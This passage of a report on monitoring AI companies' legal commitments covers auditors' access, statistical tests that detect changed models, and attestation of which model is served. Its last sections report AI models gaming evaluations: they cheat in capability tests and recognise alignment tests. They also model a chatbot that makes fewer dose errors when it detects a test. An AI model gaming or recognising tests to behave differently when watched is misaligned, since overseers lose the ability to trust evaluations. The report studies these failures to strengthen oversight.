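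The Dutch bank ING became the trustee, and S-RM, a security consultancy, became its technical expert. ING could monitor Google's internal procedures and decisions, while S-RM had the skills to judge whether technical barriers to using data worked. Google also filed quarterly reports, which the CMA published alongside its own, so rivals could read what Google said it had done and tell the CMA where they disagreed.

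Google abandoned its plan to remove the cookies, and the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025. Google's promise not to use certain personal data after the removal never took effect, so the arrangement was never tested on its hardest task, detecting misuse of that data. The CMA's experience is good evidence that a regulator can stay closely involved while a company develops a product, but it doesn't show that a trustee and an expert could have detected such misuse.

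### Court monitors and technical committees

Judges can appoint monitors too. After finding that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, a federal judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich in October 2013 to oversee Apple's antitrust compliance program at the company's expense. Apple objected to his hourly rate of $1,100 and to his requests for interviews with senior executives, and asked an appeals court to halt his work.

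The appeals court let Bromwich continue in February 2014, but only to assess whether Apple had a suitable compliance program and trained its staff in it, not to investigate whether Apple and its staff were obeying antitrust law. The monitorship ended in 2015, when the Justice Department told the judge that Apple's program had improved. Although a judge had appointed Bromwich and could punish obstruction, Bromwich could see no more than an FTC assessor could on the most important question, whether Apple was obeying the law. A settlement has to give the monitor the right to test whether the company is complying, because the title alone doesn't confer it.

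Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement with the Justice Department and several states created a standing technical committee of three experts. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff, who could read Windows source code and interview Microsoft employees.

Part of the settlement required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers, so that competitors' servers could work with Windows too. Competitors needed accurate documentation to do this. The committee's engineers tested the documentation against the software, logged the errors and checked Microsoft's corrections. Microsoft had to rewrite much of it. The settlement was due to expire in November 2007, but the court extended it in stages until May 2011, largely because of the documentation.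 (Microsoft's later failure to offer European users a choice of browser happened under a separate EU settlement, without a trustee.)

This arrangement has the best record of any of these. The committee had engineers, access to the source code and enough time, and the court supervised the company until the work was acceptable. The committee's question, whether the documentation matched the software, was also relatively clear.

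The judgment in the US Google search case, which Judge Amit Mehta finalized in late 2025, revives the model, although he imposed its terms after a trial rather than approving a settlement. Google must share some search data with qualified competitors for six years, and a technical committee helps work out how to share it and under what security conditions. Members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence and data privacy. They can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they serve, and they can't work for one in the year after. They may inspect source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. Google has appealed, and the committee is too new to judge. Its work is also closer to checking Microsoft's protocols than to checking chatbot answers, because it concerns what Google gives its competitors.

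| Arrangement | Who selects | What the checker can inspect | Who reads the reports | What followed or can follow a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting (DeepSeek) | Nobody | Whatever the company includes | The authority | Reopened case or fine |
| FTC assessor, 2012 order (Facebook) | The company | Evidence for management's own statements | The FTC, which had to request later ones; the public, redacted | Facebook replaced the control |
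| FTC assessor, 2019 order (Facebook) | The company, with board and FTC approval | All relevant unprivileged material | The FTC and the board; the public, redacted | The FTC proposed a stricter order |
| EU monitoring trustee (Amazon, AliExpress) | The company, with Commission approval | What the commitments allow | The Commission | Fine or reopened case |
| UK trustee and technical expert (Google) | The company, with CMA approval | Internal procedures and technical controls | The CMA, which published its own reports | Objection before launch, or court action |
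| Court monitor (Apple) | The judge | The compliance program | The judge and both sides | Longer monitoring or contempt |
| Technical committee (Microsoft) | One member each, plus one chosen jointly | Source code, records and staff | The government side; the court in summary | The court extended the settlement |

The company pays for the checking in every row of the table. The independent auditor in the 2026 Meta judgment is also of this type, but it has barely begun work.

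### What each kind of access can establish

A monitor checking the medicines chatbot might get anything from an ordinary account to a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

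A monitor can query the chatbot through an ordinary account. This is enough to prove that the chatbot sometimes states false doses, and a few thousand questions are enough to estimate how often it does so on those questions. Buying accounts anonymously makes it harder for a dishonest company to treat the tests differently from ordinary use. But the monitor can't tell from the answers which version of the chatbot produced them, or whether the questions resemble what patients ask.

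Logs of real conversations show what people ask about, and the company's release records show which version answered. The monitor has to draw the sample. If the company picks 3,000 conversations and the monitor finds no dangerous dose among them, the rule of three doesn't apply, because it assumes a random sample. Guidehouse faced a similar limitation when it checked Meta's arithmetic using figures Meta had supplied. Patients' conversations are private, so the monitor would probably have to read them on the company's premises with the names removed. Pharmacists would still have to grade the answers.

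**Internal test results** are quick to read and show what the company knew, but the company can easily select which ones to share. A chatbot with a true error rate of 2.5 percent has about an 18 percent chance of getting 2 percent or fewer of 1,000 questions wrong. If the company runs ten such tests with new questions each time, the chance of at least one result that good is about 86 percent. The monitor therefore needs a list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned, and should repeat a few of them.

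**Weights.** A monitor with the weights can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and confirm that the model it tested is the one in use. It can also search for failures much more efficiently, because software can use the weights to calculate how small changes to a question would alter the answer, and so steer toward wording that produces a dangerous dose. Casper and colleagues argue that both this search and fine-tuning, a short burst of extra training that can bring out abilities a model normally doesn't show, find failures that querying misses. However, finding a failure only through such a search reveals little about how often patients will encounter it. The weights also don't include the system prompt, filters or search tools, so a monitor who tests only the weights isn't testing the full system that patients use.

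**Training records** can show whether a company did the work it promised. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it filters low-quality text from its training data. An inspector could check this by comparing samples from before and after the filter, but the records can't show that the filtering reduced hallucinations. They can also reveal that a company trained its model on the test questions, which would make a good score worthless.

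The most useful evidence depends on the commitment, so more access isn't always better. For a 2 percent limit on false doses, a random sample of real conversations is more useful than the model's weights. The weights matter more when a commitment concerns something rare and severe, such as help with making a poison, because a monitor can't wait for examples to appear in the logs. For a process commitment, the training and testing records matter most.

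Companies have good reasons to guard this material, since a thief with the weights could run the model without paying to develop it. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through restricted software interfaces or at secure sites, under legal duties of confidentiality. A regulator can demand much more than permission to query a model. The EU's new procedures for evaluating general-purpose models, for example, can give evaluators the same access as the developer's own employees. A private monitor, however, has only the access that the settlement grants.

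How far the monitor should trust the company is a separate choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. PwC's reviews of Facebook would have had difficulty meeting the lowest level because they depended on management's statements. A settlement could use such a scale to specify how thoroughly the monitor should check, since the term "independent assessment" leaves that open.

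### Who could do the work?

Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on 3 December 2026 that each would hire an outside auditor by 31 December and set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to announce by that date how they will introduce internal controls, including ones to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

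The companies are to have minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the published deadlines covers what the auditors may inspect or who will read their findings. Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with a firm, but hardly enough to negotiate access to model weights. The companies could meet the deadline with an attestation much like the one PwC performed for Facebook.

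Few organizations are both skilled enough to check these commitments and independent of the developers. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research have tested leading models before release, but they are small and depend on the developers for access. The large accounting and consulting firms have thousands of staff and long experience of audits, but some have business ties to the developers. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Such ties give a firm a business relationship to protect as well as an audit fee, though they don't prove that its audit would be biased.

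The Digital Services Act has audit rules that settlements could copy. Very large platforms and search engines, which now include ChatGPT, must have an independent audit every year. The auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result.

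These rules still let the company choose its auditor. Gray proposes that the FTC hire and direct the assessor and send the bill to the company, and thinks US law on agency funding would permit this. An FTC order against Herbalife, a seller of nutrition products, already gave the agency some of this control. The FTC had to approve the auditor's work plan and budget, and could dismiss the auditor. The FTC also accused the savings company Upromise of submitting assessments that were too narrow, and then required agency approval of the next assessment's scope and design.

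An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories that normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

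The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether an answer misstates a dose. But a regulator with several AI settlements could adopt the same design at little cost. The companies would pay into a common fund, the regulator would draw a tester for each from an approved list, and a second team of pharmacists would regrade a random sample of the answers.

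## What happens to the promise when the model, the owner or the regulator changes?

In 2011 Microsoft released an update to Windows 7 that broke a promise it had made to the European Commission, and neither Microsoft nor the Commission noticed for more than a year. Checking the promise was very easy, because it only meant seeing whether a window appeared on the screen. Chatbot developers release updates more often, and the effects are harder to see. A promise can also lapse when someone buys the company or the regulator changes its mind.

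### The missing browser screen

The Commission had objected that Microsoft tied its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows. In December 2009 Microsoft settled the case by promising that for five years, European users with Internet Explorer as their default browser would see a screen offering them a choice of browsers. Microsoft's *Commitments* (2009) also covered later versions of Windows, which had to offer the screen from release. Microsoft reported on its own compliance every December, and no trustee checked it.

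Windows Update, which delivers new software to PCs, uses rules called detection logic to determine which computers receive what. When Microsoft released Service Pack 1 for Windows 7 in February 2011, its engineers needed to change the rules for the choice screen but didn't, so new PCs with the service pack did not receive the screen. Older computers still did, and Microsoft estimated that about 90 percent of the PCs that should have had it got it. Microsoft (2012) blamed a team that did not realize the rules needed changing. But according to *Commitment Issues*, a law journal article by Hinds and Eaton that draws on the Commission's decision, the engineers had electronic reminders to update the code.

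In its December 2011 report, Microsoft told the European Commission that it was complying. The Commission learned that it wasn't in June 2012, when a third party complained. Microsoft then found the error and wrote a fix within one business day. It estimated that 28 million PCs had not displayed the browser choice screen. The Commission later put the number of affected users at 15.3 million over 14 months.

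The design of the yearly reports made the error easy to miss. The commitments suggested that Microsoft count the users who had received the screen, the times it was viewed and the clicks on each browser, but not the users who should have received it. A report of 135 million deliveries looks like a success whether 135 million or 150 million computers should have received the screen. DeepSeek could likewise report to the Italian authority how many medical warnings it displayed without counting the medical answers that lacked one.

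In March 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, the Commission's first fine for broken commitments (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2013). It gave Microsoft credit for cooperating but not for having made an honest mistake. Microsoft's board had already cut the chief executive's bonus, partly because of the lapse, according to Reuters' *BELGIUM* (2013).

Hinds and Eaton report that Microsoft conceded in a letter that it had "a clear obligation, fully understood by all the relevant people at Microsoft", so nobody could blame the drafting for the breach. The precise wording made the breach easy to prove once someone had found it, but it didn't help anyone find it.

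Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner, told reporters in July 2012 that he had "trusted the company's reports were accurate", according to The Next Web (2012). After the fine, he explained that the Commission had left the monitoring to Microsoft because the commitment was straightforward, and he promised stricter arrangements (Out-Law News' *Regulator will be 'stricter' in monitoring commitments made to resolve competition concerns*). But a straightforward commitment is also easy for a regulator to check, and the settlement did not require anyone to check for compliance after each new release. An official who bought a new PC in late 2011 and switched it on would probably have discovered the breach the same day.

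### An update that passed its tests

Checks on a chatbot can miss a problem in its behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No settlement covered this behavior, but OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how its checks had failed.

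According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against good results, and it decided to release the version based on the results.

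OpenAI had combined several changes to its model, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A settlement should therefore require tests of the finished version, since every change could pass when tested separately.

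OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A monitor who tested once a year would almost certainly have missed the episode. So would one who relied on announcements, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

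OpenAI also disclosed that, at the time, it used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block releases, which matters for the medicines chatbot. It has since promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to hold back a model and to announce even subtle updates. Both promises are voluntary, and OpenAI can drop them without penalty.

### How an outsider can tell that a model has changed

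A monitor who can't rely on announcements can ask the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers. A chatbot words its answers differently each time, so the monitor has to decide whether today's answers differ from last month's by more than last month's differed from each other.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this idea into a statistical test. The monitor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference version and the same number from the current service. For any two answers to the same prompt, the software counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then calculates

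distance = average match between two old answers + average match between two new answers − 2 × average match between an old and a new answer

Suppose two old answers match at 120 positions on average, two new answers also match at 120, and an old and a new answer match at only 90. The distance is 120 + 120 − 2 × 90, or 60. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the software can shuffle all the answers into two random piles a thousand times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the monitor can conclude at the 5 percent level that the service has changed.

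In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time. The alterations included adding a hidden watermark to the text and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. The test detected the mildest form of quantization much less often. It was also somewhat less sensitive when it compared characters instead of tokens, as outsiders usually have to, but it still almost always distinguished unrelated models.

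Gao and colleagues also gave a model a little extra training on code. The test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles. Questions about medicines may therefore reveal an update meant for programmers.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced different output from Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were further from the real Llama than a different model would have been. Only two of the nine providers disclosed such changes.

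For the medicines chatbot, the monitor would collect reference answers on the day a version passes its full test, then collect new answers every week. The monitor should turn web search off so that changes to the web don't change the answers. Weekly checks will sometimes raise false alarms, so they need the same correction as any repeated test.

Even an alarm that correctly detects a change is weak evidence of harm. In the Llama study, the distance between two providers' output explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracy on programming problems. A new version may word its answers differently and still get the same doses right, so it would be unfair to penalize a developer because of an alarm alone.

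Detecting subtler changes requires a more sensitive method, such as tracking token probabilities hourly. For services that don't return probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues have since developed a cheap method that requires only the text of the answers.

### Proving which model is running

A dishonest provider might serve a cheaper model whose answers look much the same on average. The monitor can make this harder by having the provider use a seed the monitor knows. A seed is the number software starts from when it picks tokens at random, and the same seed produces the same sequence of picks. The monitor can then put the question to its own copy of the approved model with that seed and should get nearly the same answer, token for token. *DiFR* (2025), which develops this method, notes that many different ways of running a model can pass a statistical comparison, while a shared seed leaves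 far fewer. Rounding keeps the match from being perfect, although software like that of Thinking Machines could remove most of the differences.

The monitor needs the provider's cooperation and access to a trusted copy of the weights, perhaps at a secure site.

Cryptography could remove the need for a copy. The provider would publish a digital fingerprint of the approved model and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that this model had produced it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model's weights. But producing the proof takes a great deal of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition model, and they judged in 2024 that such methods scaled too poorly for large language models. Researchers have since made proofs faster, but a proof still takes far more computing than the answer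 it supports, so for now the technique suits small classifiers better than leading chatbots.

Hardware offers a kind of proof that takes less computation. Some server chips can compute a fingerprint of the software and model they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The monitor compares the signed fingerprint with that of the version that passed. This barely slows the service.

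The signature covers only what runs inside the protected part of the machine, and the filters and the search tool may run elsewhere. Unless every answer comes with its own signature, a provider could also keep one compliant server for the monitor and send patients to others. The monitor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider owns the machines, so it has the access and time to try to extract the signing key.

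All of these methods are useful mainly for extending a good test result from the day of the test to the days that follow.

### Terms that survive an update

The rewritten DeepSeek clause calls for a new test after every "major update". OpenAI's experience is a reason to define that phrase, because the company misjudged which of its updates mattered. The parties could list the events that trigger a test instead. For the medicines chatbot, the terms might look like this:

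| Event | What the developer does | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Gives 14 days' notice and early access | Runs the full test before release |
| Change to the system prompt, filters or tools | Gives notice on the same day | Runs a short test within a week |
| Unannounced change that the monitor detects | Explains it within two days | Runs a short test, or a full one if the explanation is inadequate |
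| Emergency fix or return to an old version | Acts at once and reports within 24 hours | Runs a short test afterwards |
| Retirement of a model | Submits the replacement and archives the old one | Tests the replacement against the same limits |

Running a full test after major updates and a smaller one after minor changes keeps the work manageable. If a pharmacist takes a minute to grade each answer, a full test with 3,000 answers takes 50 hours. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so testing each one would take 250 hours of grading. That is feasible, but repeating the full test after every small change to the system prompt would not be.

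A short test of 300 questions takes five hours, but it reliably catches only large increases in the error rate. Suppose the approved version states a false dose in 1 percent of answers, and the tester orders a full test after finding eight or more false doses. If an update leaves the rate at 1 percent, the tester would order a full test about once in a hundred times. If the update raises the rate to 2 percent, the tester would order one about a quarter of the time, and if it raises the rate to 5 percent, about 98 percent of the time.

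Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each raise the rate of false doses by 0.2 percentage points, the rate goes from 1 to 3 percent. Comparing consecutive versions is almost useless for catching this, because detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 percent takes about 43,000 answers from each version. Detecting the full rise by comparing the latest version with the original takes about 760 answers from each. Every comparison should therefore include the version that first passed.

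The DeepSeek clause already requires an archived copy of each version with its instructions and settings. To reproduce an answer, the tester also needs the filters, the software that ran the model and the pages the search tool returned during the test.

The archive also lets the developer restore an earlier version. OpenAI restored its old version in about a day because it still had it. A settlement could require the developer, within three days of a failed test, to restore the last version that passed. If that version has a security hole, the developer should instead stop the chatbot from answering dose questions until it has a fix. The table exempts emergencies so that the notice period doesn't delay either step.

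Microsoft offered to extend its commitments by 15 months to make up for the time it had missed. The Commission did not reduce the fine in return, but the idea is sound. A settlement can provide from the start that its term will be extended by the length of any non-compliance.

Companies like ScaleUp, the maker of NOVA AI, can't promise all of this because they offer other companies' models. They can't archive the weights or stop a supplier from retiring a model. They can still test a replacement before offering it to customers and ask for advance notice in their supplier contracts.

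### Copies that the promise doesn't reach

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's April 2026 version of V4 Flash can keep using it and selling access to it, even if DeepSeek replaces it on its own website with the July version, which guesses less.

The companies that host these copies have made no promises to the Italian authority, and they alter the models too. Chauvin and colleagues checked models hourly and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Some hosts may have made changes to save money. A host could also retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

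How much of a promise carries over to a copy depends on whether the developer changed the model itself or the service around it. If DeepSeek filters errors out of its training data, every copy benefits. The warning under the chat box, the web search and any filters on the answers are part of DeepSeek's own service, so another host has to build its own. For a model with published weights, a regulator should therefore focus more of the settlement on training and pre-release tests, when the developer can still make changes. It can pursue large hosts separately.

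Publishing a model's weights does help the monitor in one way, because researchers can still test the settlement-day version years later without negotiating for an archived copy, whatever the developer has done with its own.

### When the company is sold

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, some modeled on celebrities or cartoon figures and others presented as therapists. Several US states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. The company later voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the service.

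Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's restrictions were incomplete, that nothing required the company to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

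The states set nine conditions for any sale, but the standard contract for bidders omitted all nine, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) reports that a company called Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million deal for the business on 16 November, and that under the deal the promises about users' privacy would end once the sale closed.

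At the states' request, the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to advise it on how a sale would affect users' privacy (Nguyen, 2026, in *Keeping Kids Safe*). In late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, which involved more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those belonged to people who had registered as minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

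Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

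Leaving out minors' accounts addresses part of the states' objection about data, but it can't cover a 14-year-old who registered as an adult. It also doesn't determine what the new owner will let teenagers do when they sign up next year. On that point, the announcement states only that the buyer is "committed to maintaining" the company's safety and privacy standards, which is another voluntary promise.

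Binding promises would have put the states in a stronger position. Settlements usually bind a company's successors, but US bankruptcy law lets a court sell assets free of many claims against the seller, and a buyer may argue that those claims include the seller's obligations under the settlement. The safest course is for the court to write the promises into the order approving the sale. Outside bankruptcy, a settlement can require the company to notify the regulator before a sale and to get the buyer's written acceptance of the terms.

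A fine based on the previous year's turnover, as in EU competition law, could come to almost nothing if a newly formed company buys the business. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was formed only in November 2026 and belongs to a venture fund. A fixed sum for each day of non-compliance would not depend on the buyer's past turnover.

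A new owner also needs the means to comply. If the buyer takes the models but not the engineers, test records or archived versions, it may be unable to run the comparison the settlement requires. The settlement should list these among what must transfer with the business.

### When the regulator changes its mind

Rytr sells an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of instruction. In 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained details the user had never supplied and would mislead shoppers. The settlement, final that December, barred Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. A ban like this is easy to check because anyone with an account can see whether the feature exists.

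The FTC's order against Rytr was meant to last twenty years, but the agency set it aside after one. The commissioners had approved it by three votes to two, and one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was chairing the agency when it reconsidered. In a July 2025 plan, the White House had also told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC concluded, without regard to Rytr's compliance, that its original complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order was an undue burden.

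The objection to the original case was serious because the FTC had acted against a tool that people could use to deceive others, but had not identified any shopper deceived by a Rytr review. Regulators also need a way to end an order that has outlived its purpose, as Britain's competition authority did when Google gave up its plan to remove cookies from Chrome. The facts had changed in Google's case, whereas with Rytr the main change was in who ran the agency and what the government wanted from it.

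A developer that expects the next officials to cancel its settlement order has less reason to build an expensive testing program, and a competitor that never settled has no reason to build one.

A court order is harder to undo, because a judge has to agree. It also helps if several parties can enforce the order. If one attorney general loses interest in the 2026 Meta judgment, others can still go to court.

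But a regulator can abandon a promise without canceling it, by no longer reading the reports. Outsiders may never find out, since many of the reports are confidential. A settlement can guard against this by requiring the tester to publish the error rate of each version. Researchers and other authorities could then see whether the chatbot began stating more false doses after the regulator stopped reading the reports.

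## Can a system pass the test and still break the promise?

A published error rate is useful only if the system behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test. In the 1990s, US regulators found that truck engines that had passed a laboratory test polluted far more on the highway.

### Clean in the laboratory

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) test for new truck engines simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. At steady highway speeds, the engines' computers switched to a mode that saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. The EPA counted 1.3 million such engines from seven companies, emitting up to three times the permitted level. US law calls a device that weakens emission controls in normal driving a "defeat device".

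The EPA's test left out highway cruising, where long-distance trucks spend most of their time. An engine could therefore run clean in every condition the EPA measured and dirty on the highway without detecting the test, though Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* quotes Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, as saying that the engine "knew when it was being tested". The companies denied breaking the law and felt betrayed, saying the EPA had known about their designs, as Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports.

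The companies settled in October 1998 and paid $83.4 million in penalties. The EPA put their total spending at more than $1 billion. They also agreed to meet the 2004 emission standards 15 months early. More important here, most accepted a second limit alongside the laboratory one. Emissions could not exceed 1.25 times the laboratory standard anywhere in a wide zone of ordinary engine speeds and loads. The settlements also provided for measuring emissions from trucks in use.

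A limit that covers a whole zone is harder to game because the manufacturer can't predict which combination of speed and load a tester will choose. A chatbot settlement could do the same by applying its 2 percent limit on false doses to any fair sample of ordinary questions, including ones that are misspelled or asked late in a long conversation.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized the test from clues such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. When the clues didn't indicate a test, the software switched off some of the emission controls. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software, and they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to Fortune's *Volkswagen Faces Sweeping Reforms as Part of Its U.S. Settlement* (2017). Researchers at West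 Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on real roads with portable measuring equipment, of a kind the university had developed for the truck settlements of 1998.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017), Volkswagen admitted that the software did this and agreed to a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a new testing program. For three model years, Volkswagen had to road-test a third of its certified "test groups", families of cars with similar engines and emission controls. The EPA could choose the groups, and Volkswagen had to take each car at random from normal production so that it couldn't prepare a special one.

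An outside tester also had to check two groups a year, normally the best-selling ones. It drove on public roads, in temperatures that the laboratory test didn't cover, and used its own methods, which it had to write down before starting. Volkswagen had to publish the results and could not claim they were confidential. The outside tester needed to test only one car per group, or six cars in three years. That can work for engines because cars with the same parts and software behave much alike, but a tester would learn far less about a chatbot from one conversation.

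Volkswagen also had to separate the staff who tested cars for certification from those who developed them. It proposed three candidates for independent auditor and paid the one the government picked. The auditor had to agree not to work for the company for two years afterwards. The decree gave the auditor access to documents, databases and test sites, and Volkswagen had to answer any finding of noncompliance within 60 days.

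The auditor was Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general. Volkswagen said his last report, in June 2020, found no new violations. That finding is narrower than it sounds, because US law had no standard for using road tests to decide whether a car qualified for certification, as the decree acknowledges. Volkswagen could therefore keep its promise by running and publishing the tests, whatever they showed. A high reading would have been a reason to investigate but would not in itself have been a breach.

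Road testing later led to a second settlement with Cummins, one of the seven engine makers that settled in 1998. Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices and to recall more than 600,000 Ram pickup trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in ‘Defeat Device’ Settlement* (2024) reports that the EPA found the devices through testing it began after the Volkswagen scandal.

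### Training for a known test

The simplest way to get a chatbot through a test without improving it is to train it on the questions. Suppose the regulator publishes 1,000 questions about doses, and the developer adds them to the training data with the right answers. The chatbot might then give five false doses on the published questions and 30 on 1,000 new ones of the same difficulty. It would meet the 2 percent limit on the first set and exceed it on the second.

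The developer may not intend this. People discuss published tests online, and the discussions end up in training data. Engineers who choose between model versions by their scores on one test will tend to pick the version that happens to suit that test. A model with web access might find the answers online. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations, by exploiting a flaw in a task or its surroundings instead of doing the task as intended.

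Secret questions prevent much of this, but a question stays secret only until the tester uses it, because typing it into the chatbot leaves a copy in the developer's logs. The rewritten DeepSeek clause therefore calls for new questions in every test. It is still worth keeping a few hundred old ones, because a chatbot that does much better on the old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty has probably trained on them.

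### Treating the tester differently

A company can also do what Volkswagen did and give the tester a different product. Researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate an audit so that the audited system looks better than the one the public uses. New questions don't prevent this, because the company only has to recognize the tester's account.

A milder case happened in public in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular ranking where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one for download. It had labeled the entry "experimental", so this wasn't a secret switch, but anyone who chose the model because of its rank got a different version from the one people had voted on.

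Volkswagen's settlement dealt with this by having testers take cars at random from production. Someone testing a chatbot can similarly use ordinary accounts that the company can't link to the tester, or obtain technical proof of which model is answering. Ordinary accounts are cheap, but 3,000 questions about doses from a handful of new accounts would look odd, so the tester has to spread the questions over many accounts and several weeks.

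### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognized the test. A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes many descriptions of AI tests, and test questions often look artificial.

Recent models often show signs of recognizing tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by a group called Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released after the company's Italian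 settlement, noted in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as another model that can tell when it is being evaluated.

The 96 percent figure shows that Mythos 5.2 very often raised the possibility of a test when it was in one, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. A model that suspected a test in nearly every conversation would score just as high without being able to tell tests from ordinary use. The figure also doesn't show whether the model behaved differently as a result of its suspicion, which a regulator needs to know before deciding whether to trust a test.

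### When recognition changes behavior

Suppose the medicines chatbot recognizes 80 percent of test questions as tests. It states a false dose in 1 percent of the answers where it recognizes a test and in 4 percent of the others. The measured rate is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

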